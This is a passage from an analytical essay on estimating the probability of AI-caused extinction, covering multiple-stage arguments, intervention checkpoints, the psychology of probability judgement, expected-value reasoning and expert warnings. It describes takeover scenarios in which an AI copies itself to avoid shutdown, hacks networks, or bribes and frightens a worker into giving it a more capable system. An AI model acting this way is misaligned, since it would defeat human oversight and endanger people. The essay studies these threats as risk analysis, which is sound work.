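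Harms's best point concerns the third escape. Several of the Bulldog's reasons for expecting better methods to work, such as steering a model with rewards and training it in many different situations, are reasons for expecting ordinary training to work. The Bulldog has already assumed by this stage that ordinary training failed, so he is counting the same evidence twice. Harms suggested merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success, which is what they imply together. That wouldn't change the product, but it would make the Bulldog's optimism about alignment much easier to see.

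On the fourth, Harms used the Bulldog's method against him by splitting it into steps. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is only 33%, well short of the Bulldog's 60%. But this argument has the usual weakness of multiple-stage arguments, since whatever made people unite against an AI would probably also make them want to ban it. If each step had a 90% chance given the ones before, the total would be 59%.

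The last escape the Bulldog suggested was that an AI might need to run experiments it couldn't hide. Harms answered that people who had missed or ignored every warning wouldn't necessarily stop it from experimenting openly. By then the AI would probably have money, human allies and access to laboratories. The chain rule requires this sort of adjustment, and the Bulldog's 20% seems to allow too little for it.

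To estimate roughly how much these objections matter, suppose that learning that ordinary training had failed should cut the chance of the third escape from 70% to 30%, and that Harms's 33% is right for the fourth. The risk then rises from 2.6% to about 10%. That is a large correction, but 10% is still far from the near-certainty the Bulldog was arguing against. To reach near-certainty, someone has to disagree with him about how well training works, and the multiple-stage fallacy has no bearing on that.

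Harms also attacked the Bulldog's remark that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves a lot of uncertainty. An outside view judges a claim by how similar claims have fared. Harms imagined someone who splits the next hundred years into one-year stages and decides that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence feels about right for each. Multiplied together, those figures imply a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Cautious-sounding figures can therefore produce a high risk as easily as a low one, depending on whether survival or catastrophe is the outcome that requires every stage to go a certain way.

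He would use two stages instead: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might be fine. This removes the double counting. But Carlsmith had warned that using very few premises can make it hard to see how much an argument requires, and "it might be fine" covers almost everything that Harms and the Bulldog disagree about.

### Checkpoints along the way

Some critics argue similarly, but without numbers, that an AI would have to get past so many points where people could intervene that a catastrophe is hard to take seriously. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints for intervention argument. In their account, people can decide not to build a superintelligence, as Pinker advises. They can keep control of the electricity and chips it needs, stop short of a fully automated economy, and refuse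 it access to weapons. If those measures fail, they can switch it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn off the computers if an AI tried to wipe them out, although he has since expressed more concern.

Swoboda and colleagues separate the decision to build a superintelligence from the checkpoints that come afterwards. They find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence would be far better than people at persuasion and planning. It could earn money on financial markets, hack into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off.

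In the model above, failures at the later checkpoints share a cause, because an AI able to get round one checkpoint could probably get round the others. Multiplying the four chances of failure as if they were independent would therefore badly understate the risk.

But that reply works only if the AI is superintelligent. Karnofsky's human-level AIs would find it harder to hack every network and persuade every official. Some might be caught while others got through, so four checkpoints could work better against them than one.

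Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the decision not to build, but they note that it depends on people recognising a dangerous system in advance and agreeing to stop. AI models have developed abilities that their makers didn't predict, and tools for examining how they work internally can give misleading results. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined. Amodei's appeal in 2026 for the industry to slow down suggests that attitudes have shifted since then, but it doesn't commit companies to slowing down.

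Even if every checkpoint were real, the argument would prove only that people will have chances to prevent a catastrophe, not that they will take them. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed mostly about whether people will use those chances.

### How people judge chains of events

Yudkowsky objects that splitting an event into stages makes it look too unlikely. Psychologists have mostly found the opposite error, that people who judge a combination of events as a whole overestimate its probability.

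In an experiment published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

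Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. That can't explain the result of another experiment in the same paper, with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations that year. The average estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. Adding the invasion made the story less probable but more believable, because it gave the analysts a reason for the break.

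This predicts that a detailed account of an AI takeover will seem more likely than it is. When Karnofsky describes AIs renting a secret headquarters and making weapons there, each detail makes the outcome easier to picture but also adds something that might not happen. A detailed account of governments noticing the plot and defeating it would also seem more likely than it is. The error therefore favours whoever tells the better story, which in this debate has often been the people describing disaster.

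Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to reduce this error. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of participants gave the second group the higher percentage. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. A reader could do the same with an argument about AI by asking in how many of 100 possible futures the first stage happens, and then in how many of those the second does. This also makes it harder to forget that the second probability assumes the first stage has happened.

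Maya Bar-Hillel had tested longer chains in 1973. Participants could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet wins only 48% of the time (0.9⁷) and the single draw wins 50%. The usual explanation is that people start from the 90% and don't come down far enough.

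This predicts that an argument with several very plausible premises will persuade people too easily. Listeners to an argument like Harris's are especially likely to make this error, since nobody asks them to multiply the premises' probabilities.

Bar-Hillel's result is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument. Her participants knew the probability of each draw, and the draws were independent, so they could only go wrong in combining the probabilities. Silver combined his figures correctly, so any mistake he made was in choosing them. People are therefore likely to overestimate how probable an argument is when they judge it as a whole, and may underestimate it when they break the argument into stages. Making both estimates and comparing them, as the superforecasters did, at least shows how much they differ.

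Other experiments have looked at how people reason when one uncertain conclusion depends on another. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 70% chance that a noise comes from the brakes. If it does, the car has an 80% chance of failing its inspection, and if it doesn't, a 10% chance. The overall chance of failing is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. In 1973 Charles Gettys, Clinton Kelly and Cameron Peterson reported that people facing problems of this kind tend to treat the most likely answer at the first stage as certain, which would lead the driver to put the chance of failing at 80%.

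Samuel Johnson, Thomas Merchant and Frank Keil found the same habit in eight studies published in 2020. Participants learned of two possible explanations for something, one more plausible than the other. They agreed that the less plausible one might be true, but ignored it when predicting what would happen next.

In a long argument about AI, the direction of this error depends on the probabilities a person starts with. Soares gave each of the six premises more than 50%. If he treated them all as certain, his 69% probability of catastrophe would become 100%. Carlsmith gave two of them 40%. If he treated those two as false, his 5% would become zero. Two people with a real but limited disagreement could end up with one thinking catastrophe is inevitable and the other thinking it is impossible.

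## Counting the routes to catastrophe and to survival

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, meaning that its conclusion needs every premise. Many people who expect a catastrophe reply that it has many possible routes and that any one of them would be enough, which makes their argument disjunctive. The limits on its probability mirror those for a set of premises:

largest of p₁, …, pₙ ≤ probability that at least one route happens ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

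If the right-hand side is above 1, the maximum is 1. For five routes with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one happens ranges from 10%, if they all happen together or not at all, to 50%, if no two can both happen. It is 41% if they are independent. Adding a route never lowers this chance, and raises it only if the new route could happen when none of the others does.

### What has to go right

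In 2022 Soares complained that people had misunderstood his pessimism. He put the chance of ruin from AI within our lifetimes above 90%, and some readers thought he was predicting that the world would somehow hit a small target. He thinks survival is the small target, because so many things have to go right:

- At least one leading developer must know a way of using AI that would make the world safe, and must have time to carry it out carefully.
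- Researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, often without a powerful AI to study.
- The developer's managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, notice warning signs and keep the technology from leaking.

If survival requires all of these, a single failure is enough for ruin. Soares admits that some items can make up for others. For example, a very good technical solution might make it less important that companies cooperate. One reader pointed out that the list leaves out the premise that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity.

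Soares expected critics to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the problems he lists are correlated, because a world competent enough to solve one would probably solve others. He said his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he lists.

Suppose, for example, that ten things must go right, and there is a 20% chance that the world is competent. Each thing has a 90% chance of going right in a competent world and a 40% chance otherwise, which makes 50% overall. Multiplying the ten 50% probabilities as if they were independent gives a 0.1% chance of survival, but the correct answer is 7%, nearly all of it from the competent world. The risk of ruin is still 93%, mostly because the example assumes an 80% chance that the world is incompetent. A reader who has more confidence in governments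 and companies than Soares does could accept his whole list and still reject his conclusion.

Disjunctive reasoning is more convincing when it supports a single premise. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI able to do science and engineering would quickly outperform people, because any one of several advantages, such as greater speed or much better mathematical ability, would be enough. A critic has to answer each of these points, but even if they all hold, they show only that the AI would be very capable.

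### Easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book goes further and treats the choice of route as unimportant. They admit they can't predict when a superintelligence will arrive or what the headlines will be before it does, but they think what happens afterwards is an "easy call". *Resources for Introduction* returns to the difference between hard calls and easy ones. Nobody can calculate the path of every molecule in an ice cube, yet anyone can predict that it will melt. Similarly, an amateur who plays Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can expect to lose.

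If the comparison with chess holds, it is a strong answer to people who multiply the probabilities of successive stages. Any particular sequence of forty moves is extremely unlikely, but that does not make Stockfish unlikely to win.

Quirk objects in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* that the ice cube analogy suggests as much confidence as people have in a law of nature. That confidence comes from experience as well as theory, because people have watched ice melt and lost to chess programs many times. Nobody has seen a conflict with a superintelligence, so the prediction is only as good as the reasons for thinking the conflict would resemble a chess game.

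Chess players start with equal forces, but an AI might begin with far fewer resources than humanity has, and intelligence can't always make up for the shortage. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing ten games against Stockfish, which started each game without its queen, and losing only one. One reply is Karnofsky's point that people may voluntarily hand over control of factories and weapons, so an AI could wait until it had the stronger position.

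Chess players can also see the whole board and know what each move does. But Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* suggests that elections, wars and other large social events may be too complex for anyone to predict or control perfectly, however clever they are. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could plan a takeover in detail from the start. It is a weaker reason to think that people would win, since they would face the same complexity and an AI wouldn't need perfect control to outdo them.

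A chess opponent is also trying to win. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper identifies three premises that the book defends at length. A superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost certainly want something that destroyed humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this would fail. She thinks the book also relies on two premises that it barely defends:

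- Nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the ability to form and pursue long-term goals.
- Waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

Piper accepts that a hostile superintelligence would win. She compares people planning to contain one to five-year-olds planning to steal biscuits, who don't know which clues will give them away to a parent. But she thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about whether anyone has to build such an opponent. Many people imagine a much better version of ChatGPT that helps to cure cancer and has no projects of its own.

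According to Lawfare's review, the book argues that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want, and it describes Stockfish as "wanting" to win because the program defends its pieces and sets traps. But this kind of wanting is limited to the chessboard, just as AlphaGo's skill is limited to Go. Systems that carry out long tasks in the world are better evidence, and Piper notes that companies are already trying to build AI employees. These efforts make the undefended premise about goals more plausible, but the outcome is still harder to predict than a game against Stockfish.

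### A complete list of ways to die

People who doubt that AI could kill everyone often ask how it would happen. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, answer by sorting every possible case according to who, if anyone, intended to kill. They tell one story for each category:

| Who intended to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's story |
|---|---|
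| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and become most of the world's workers and customers. Solar panels for machines become more profitable than farms, and people starve. |
| A state | Armies program drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and small border violations escalate into a world war. |
| An institution | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease, hoping to bargain with a vaccine that only it has. |
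| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in a simulated world until they have removed every flaw. |
| An AI | A social media AI bribes and frightens a worker into giving it a more capable system, and the two seize the internet. |

The intention may be to kill only some people, as long as nearly everyone dies. When a scenario fits several categories, Critch and Tsimerman put it in the first that applies, so every scenario in which AI leads to the killing of nearly all humans belongs to exactly one category.

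This is useful for planning because it shows that making AI systems benevolent would still leave other ways for people to die. The story in which nobody intends to kill, for instance, resembles gradual disempowerment. But a complete list doesn't show how likely each item is. Anyone killed by a meteorite next year will be indoors, in a vehicle or outdoors, and a fatal strike is extremely unlikely in all three places. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities and say they don't regard any of these events as inevitable.

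Each route also depends on several steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest. They add that an argument for extinction has to explain why people scattered across the world, in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive or adapt. For example, a war between drone fleets could be the worst disaster in history and still leave survivors on remote islands.

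The routes may also share steps. In four of the five stories, robots or drones have become good enough to do the work of soldiers or labourers, so slow progress in robotics would make all four less likely. Suppose each of five routes has four steps, and each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that at least one route is completed is 28% if the routes are independent, but 19% if all five begin with the same two steps.

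### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list the ways in which humanity might escape. Humanity survives if either premise of their argument for catastrophe is false: AI may never become extremely powerful, or it may do so without destroying humanity. They describe two ways for each to happen:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
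- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying them.

"Destroy" here includes a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. The argument covers a few thousand years, so the obstacles or the ban would have to last a very long time.

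Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of failure, judging each story as if the ones before it had failed. These are some of their examples, with a row for 20% added:

| Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
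| 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 41% |
| 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

People who disagree moderately about each story can therefore disagree far more about the probability of destruction. The pessimist in the bottom row thinks each story is nine times as likely to fail as the optimist in the top row does, so their estimates differ by a factor of 6,561.

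Cappelen and colleagues think each story has serious problems. For example, a ban would need worldwide agreement even though every country would gain by breaking it, and oversight depends on people and equipment that sometimes fail. They conclude that the risk is at least 5% and that optimists can avoid this conclusion only by being very confident. They say that someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance between them must still give alignment or oversight a 75% chance of working to bring the risk down to 5%.

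Those figures sound demanding partly because each one covers two stories. An optimist can reach 80% by giving each plateau story a 55% chance, and 75% by giving alignment and oversight 50% each. Giving each of the four stories 53% is enough to bring the risk below 5%. The optimist might be wrong about the stories, but doesn't need to be especially confident in any of them.

The calculation also depends on readers adjusting each layer's chance of failure for the failures before it. In the example of careless and careful worlds, each stage had a 50% chance on its own, but four such layers of protection would all fail 33% of the time, compared with 6% if they were independent. Grossi (2025) likewise argues in *What are the odds?* that, for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the relationships between the layers make destruction more likely than it first appears.

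The list may leave out some ways to survive. Dung suggests a world with many superhuman AIs, some of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He argues that Cappelen and colleagues' method gives an upper bound on the risk, since every survival story they miss would lower the estimate. Adding an "anything else" category wouldn't solve this, because nobody can judge how likely a group of futures is without some idea of what it contains.

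In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept both the upper bound and the additional story, but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their list to the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. It would be strange if the real reason wasn't on the list. But people know why friends miss parties because it has happened many times, while nobody has experience of how civilisations survive superintelligence. Even so, adding a single missing story changes the estimate only modestly unless that story is quite likely. Giving Dung's story a 20% chance if the others fail would lower the 6% in the table to 5%.

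### Middling guesses in both directions

Soares lists conditions for survival and says all of them must be met, while Cappelen and colleagues say that meeting any one condition on their list is enough. A cautious person who gave every condition a 50% chance would therefore conclude from Soares's list that survival is unlikely, and from the other list that it is likely.

| How someone splits the question | Risk with 4 items at 50% | Risk with 10 items at 50% |
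|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe happens only if every item goes wrong | 6% | 0.1% |
| Survival happens only if every item goes right | 94% | 99.9% |

Both rows treat the items as independent. The difference between them doesn't come from any fact about AI, and it grows as the list gets longer. Harms's century of one-year stages has the same structure as the bottom row, so a 99% chance of surviving each year becomes a 63% chance of doom over the century.

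Cappelen and colleagues use similar reasoning against oversight when they argue that small risks accumulate over thousands of years. A 99.9% chance of surviving each year implies a 63% chance of destruction over a thousand years. This result depends on the risk staying the same. If the risk is 1% in the first year and falls by a tenth each year after that, the total never exceeds about 10%. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI to keep gaining new abilities that existing safeguards don't cover, which would bring new periods of danger. That may be right, but it is a prediction about safety research that doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

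The writer Zack Davis used the multiple-stage fallacy against Yudkowsky in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI becomes stronger than people, and that nobody will deal with all of them correctly on the first attempt. The optimist asks whether this is the fallacy the pessimist usually complains about. If the changes are independent and people have a 95% chance of handling each one, they have only a 29% chance of handling them all. For a 90% chance of handling them all, they would need about a 99.6% chance on each.

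The optimist points out that a sceptic could have "proved" in this way that image generators were impossible. An image generator has to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, which colours go together and so on, and the sceptic could have assigned each task its own chance of failure. Image generators work because a system that learns one of these things well will probably learn the others. The pessimist calls the question stupid and doesn't answer it.

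One reader's better answer was to look at how developers have dealt with earlier problems. A team that fixed three faults only after each had caused trouble has given no reason to expect that it will prevent a fourth, while a team that prevented all three deserves somewhat more confidence. People can therefore study how the items are connected, although success with harmless faults may be a poor guide to success with dangerous ones.

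People can also exaggerate a risk by counting overlapping routes twice. Someone might give a 20% chance each to a misaligned AI, an engineered disease and a war between machines killing everyone, and add these up to 60%. But a misaligned AI might use a disease or start a war, so the total would count some futures more than once. Critch and Tsimerman's rule prevents this by assigning each future to the first category that fits, although someone could still give each category too high a figure.

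### How lists change people's estimates

Psychologists have found that people tend to give the items on a list probabilities that add up to too much. In research published in 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%. When the researchers asked about types of natural cause separately, the average estimates were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Dividing up unnatural causes in the same way raised that estimate from 32% to 53%. The separate estimates therefore added up to 126%, when they should have added up to 100% because each death was counted under only one cause.

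Unpacking can make an estimate more or less accurate. More than nine in ten American deaths were natural, so unpacking brought the estimate for natural causes closer to the truth and moved the estimate for unnatural causes further from it. A reader who puts the probability of human extinction at 5% might read Critch and Tsimerman's five stories, give each of them 3%, and arrive at 15%. The reader may not be able to tell whether the estimate rose because they remembered real dangers or simply because they saw a longer list.

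An earlier experiment tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. Participants who saw a list of six named causes gave "all other problems" about 8%. Another group saw the list with three of those causes removed and gave "all other problems" only 14%, when they should have given it about 47%.

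This supports Dung's worry about missing survival stories, since a list of four could easily seem more complete than it is. The same worry applies equally to missing disasters. Dung recommends listing both the ways to survive, which give an upper bound on the risk, and the ways to be destroyed, which give a lower bound. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

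## From a small probability to drastic action

Someone who considers both the ways humanity could survive AI and the ways it could die out may still conclude that extinction is unlikely, perhaps 1%. That figure can be the modest premise of an argument for drastic action, because many people think even a 1% chance of extinction would justify extraordinary measures. A critic who persuades someone to lower their estimate from 50% to 1% may therefore change that person's view of what to do much less than the size of the drop suggests.

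Gowers gives the example of Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026, immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety, and then set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty would probably do more good than mathematicians can, but he thinks the problem needs everyone's help. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

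### From a probability to a decision

An expected value is an average that weights each possible result by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning £500 has an expected value of 50p, so it is a poor buy at £1. The same method applied to extinction looks like this:

1. Extinction from AI has a probability of 1%.
2. It would kill about 8.3 billion people.
3. The expected number of deaths is therefore 83 million, roughly as many as in the Second World War.
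4. A certain measure would cut the probability from 1% to 0.9%.
5. The measure would therefore save 8.3 million lives in expectation.
6. If its costs are less bad than 8.3 million deaths, people should adopt it.

The decision depends on how much a measure would reduce the risk, not on the 83 million, though that is the most striking number here. A measure that doesn't reduce the risk saves nobody, whether the risk is 1% or 90%. The size of the reduction is usually the hardest figure to support.

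Gowers's figure of eight million lives requires mathematicians to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If they removed only a thousandth of a 1% risk, they would save 83,000 lives in expectation. A lower estimate of the risk makes the argument sound more cautious, but reaching eight million then requires a bolder claim about how much of the risk mathematicians can remove. They would have to remove one five-hundredth of a 50% risk, but a tenth of a 1% risk.

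The calculation also leaves out any harm the measure might do. Suppose a worldwide ban on advanced AI would halve the 1% risk, saving about 41 million lives in expectation. If enforcing the ban added a 5% chance of a war that killed a billion people, the added risk of war would kill 50 million in expectation. These figures are invented, but leaving war out of the calculation amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

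Some people reply that extinction is far worse than any war because it also prevents all later generations from existing. That may be true, but later generations also count when judging the harm a ban could do, since it might delay a technology that would have saved humanity from something else. The comparison is then between two small changes in the chance of extinction.

### Pascal's mugging

Counting future generations can make almost any probability seem large enough to justify drastic action. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is worth more than anything finite.

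Yudkowsky gave the name "Pascal's mugging" to a version of Pascal's wager without infinities, and Bostrom later retold it with Pascal as the victim. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, in return for a reward tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger offers more. If Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in a trillion, the mugger can promise a quadrillion days of happy life, which makes the expected gain a thousand days. However low Pascal sets the probability, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh it. Most people are sure that Pascal should keep his wallet, though philosophers disagree about which step of the calculation is wrong.

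An estimate of 5%, such as Carlsmith's original one, or of 10% is nothing like this. People insure their homes against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in any year, and nobody would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. A healthy forty-year-old has perhaps a 2 or 3% chance of dying from any cause in the next ten years, so a 10% risk from AI over that period would be the main threat to their life. Nor does the argument need future generations at these probabilities:

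| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive today |
|---|---|
| 10% | 830 million |
| 1% | 83 million |
| 0.1% | 8.3 million |
| One in a million | 8,300 |
| One in a billion | 8 |

A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to eight expected deaths, which might justify a new road crossing but hardly a worldwide ban. To justify drastic action at that probability, someone has to count future people as well. Adding ten quadrillion of them, for example, brings the expected deaths to ten million. If that is still not enough, they can assume an even larger future population, and the argument then works much like Pascal's mugging. Nobody can distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion for risks this small, or say with any confidence whether a given measure would raise or lower the probability.

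A very small probability can deserve attention when good evidence supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the rare large ones. Watching for asteroids with telescopes is also cheap and unlikely to make an impact more probable.

One person's small chance of preventing extinction can be an equal share of a substantial effect, as when many people pay for a flood barrier. If a thousand mathematicians together cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, each of them contributes about one chance in a million of preventing extinction. To someone deciding whether to help, those odds may seem like the mugger's offer, but his promise would be no more credible if a thousand people gave him their wallets.

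### Whether the number means anything

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the probability that the calculation starts from. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by citing similar past events, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record, and that none of these is available for extinction from AI.

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animals and with the industrial revolution, but neither shows how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. Data on AI itself don't help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend line of deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology and not the kind that worries people. Researchers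 can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids, but they have no comparable theory of AI and politics.

People have to estimate the probability by judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after months of trying to persuade one another, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% to extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

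Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record wouldn't show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never reports a figure below 1%. With one common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Someone could therefore have an excellent record and still say 1% when the true probability was one in a million. This is a strong objection to trusting an estimate of 1%, but a weaker one to trusting 10%, because by the same formula a forecaster who never went below 10% could be detected after something like ten thousand forecasts.

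They conclude that governments should not use such numbers to justify restricting AI development, and should prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to choose a policy. Suppose a measure would halve the risk, but its downsides would be as bad as a million deaths. A government that rejects it because the downsides outweigh the benefits is acting as if the risk were below 0.024%, about a sixteenth of the superforecasters' median. The risk might be that low, but the fact that nobody knows the risk is no reason to think it is. One reader similarly objected that when Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, they are judging the same probabilities they consider too unreliable to use.

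Their point about legitimacy is a better defence. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and someone's hunch isn't one. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for closing a company than for paying researchers to study the danger, but it doesn't show that only a measured frequency could be enough.

A low probability of disaster may already assume that people will act to prevent it. An astronomer who sees an asteroid approaching might put the chance of disaster near zero because she expects people to deflect it. Her low estimate would be no reason to cancel the deflection. Similarly, if someone gives AI a 1% chance of killing everyone because they expect governments to intervene, the 1% is no argument against intervening. A policymaker needs to estimate the risk both with and without the intervention.

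In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests asking how strong the evidence is on each side of the argument. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with only three faces visible. One of those three has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability for rolling a star. But only one of the six faces definitely has a star, and as many as four might.

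Two experts can both report a 25% chance of extinction while knowing very different amounts. One might have evidence that supports extinction to degree 0.25 and safety to degree 0.75, leaving nothing unknown. The other might assign 0.001 to extinction, 0.003 to safety and 0.996 to ignorance. Each reports 25% because a quarter of their evidence points to extinction. The second expert has far more to learn, so a government advised by that expert has a stronger reason to fund research before doing anything irreversible, though it must still decide what companies may do in the meantime.

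### Cowen and Alexander on deep uncertainty

Uncertainty about what AI will do leads some people to worry and others to see little point in worrying. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (March 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead with AI. He pointed out that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had any real idea of what would follow. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also thought that long arguments about the future tend to make people gloomy, because destruction is much easier to describe than how a complicated society might hold together.

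Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He took Cowen to be arguing that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect from it.

He considered several ways of rescuing Cowen's argument. One is that inventions almost never kill everyone. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and humanity survived them all. But Alexander could answer that about a dozen human-like species have given rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%, so someone has to argue for one over the other. (His history of human evolution is very simplified, but the difficulty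 of choosing remains.)

Another objection is that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities. Alexander replied that the aliens might be missionaries, scientists or traders looking for uranium, but that thinking of more harmless possibilities doesn't make the ship any safer. Several unlikely routes to extinction can also add up to a substantial risk.

Alexander is less convincing when he says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a 50% probability. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", which nobody can judge because the words mean nothing. As with the factory's cubes, the probability depends on how someone divides the possibilities. His own estimate for AI, 33%, does not rely on this rule, and he said he reached it by thinking about the question at length.

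Cowen also had an argument that doesn't depend on the probability of extinction. He expected to be asked whether anyone would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing, and answered that staying put isn't an option. He thought the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, and that halting AI would mean facing the upheaval without AI's benefits, or letting China take the lead. Whether to board such a plane does depend on the alternative. Boarding might be better than staying on a burning island, even though a traveller who could safely wait for another flight should do so.

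Both travellers know equally little about the plane, so their uncertainty can't settle what they should do. Cowen's conclusion depends on the island being on fire, and Alexander barely discusses that claim, apart from joking that American society is superb at strangling innovation. The claim needs evidence about whether countries could agree to slow down and what would be lost by delaying. Cowen said only that he didn't think international cooperation was possible, a fairly confident forecast that sits uneasily with his radical agnosticism.

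### The warnings from Anthropic

These questions reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

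The figure that made headlines came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had earlier defended a version of the counting argument. He replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. This is a much stronger claim than Coxon's "could", though it allows several more years.

Hubinger gave no calculation in his post. His stated reason for concern was that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. He is very well placed to know this, and it is good evidence that alignment could fail. It is much weaker evidence that a failure would kill everyone, or that this would happen within ten years. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called the estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*, which shows that another eminent expert shares the worry but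 adds no new evidence.

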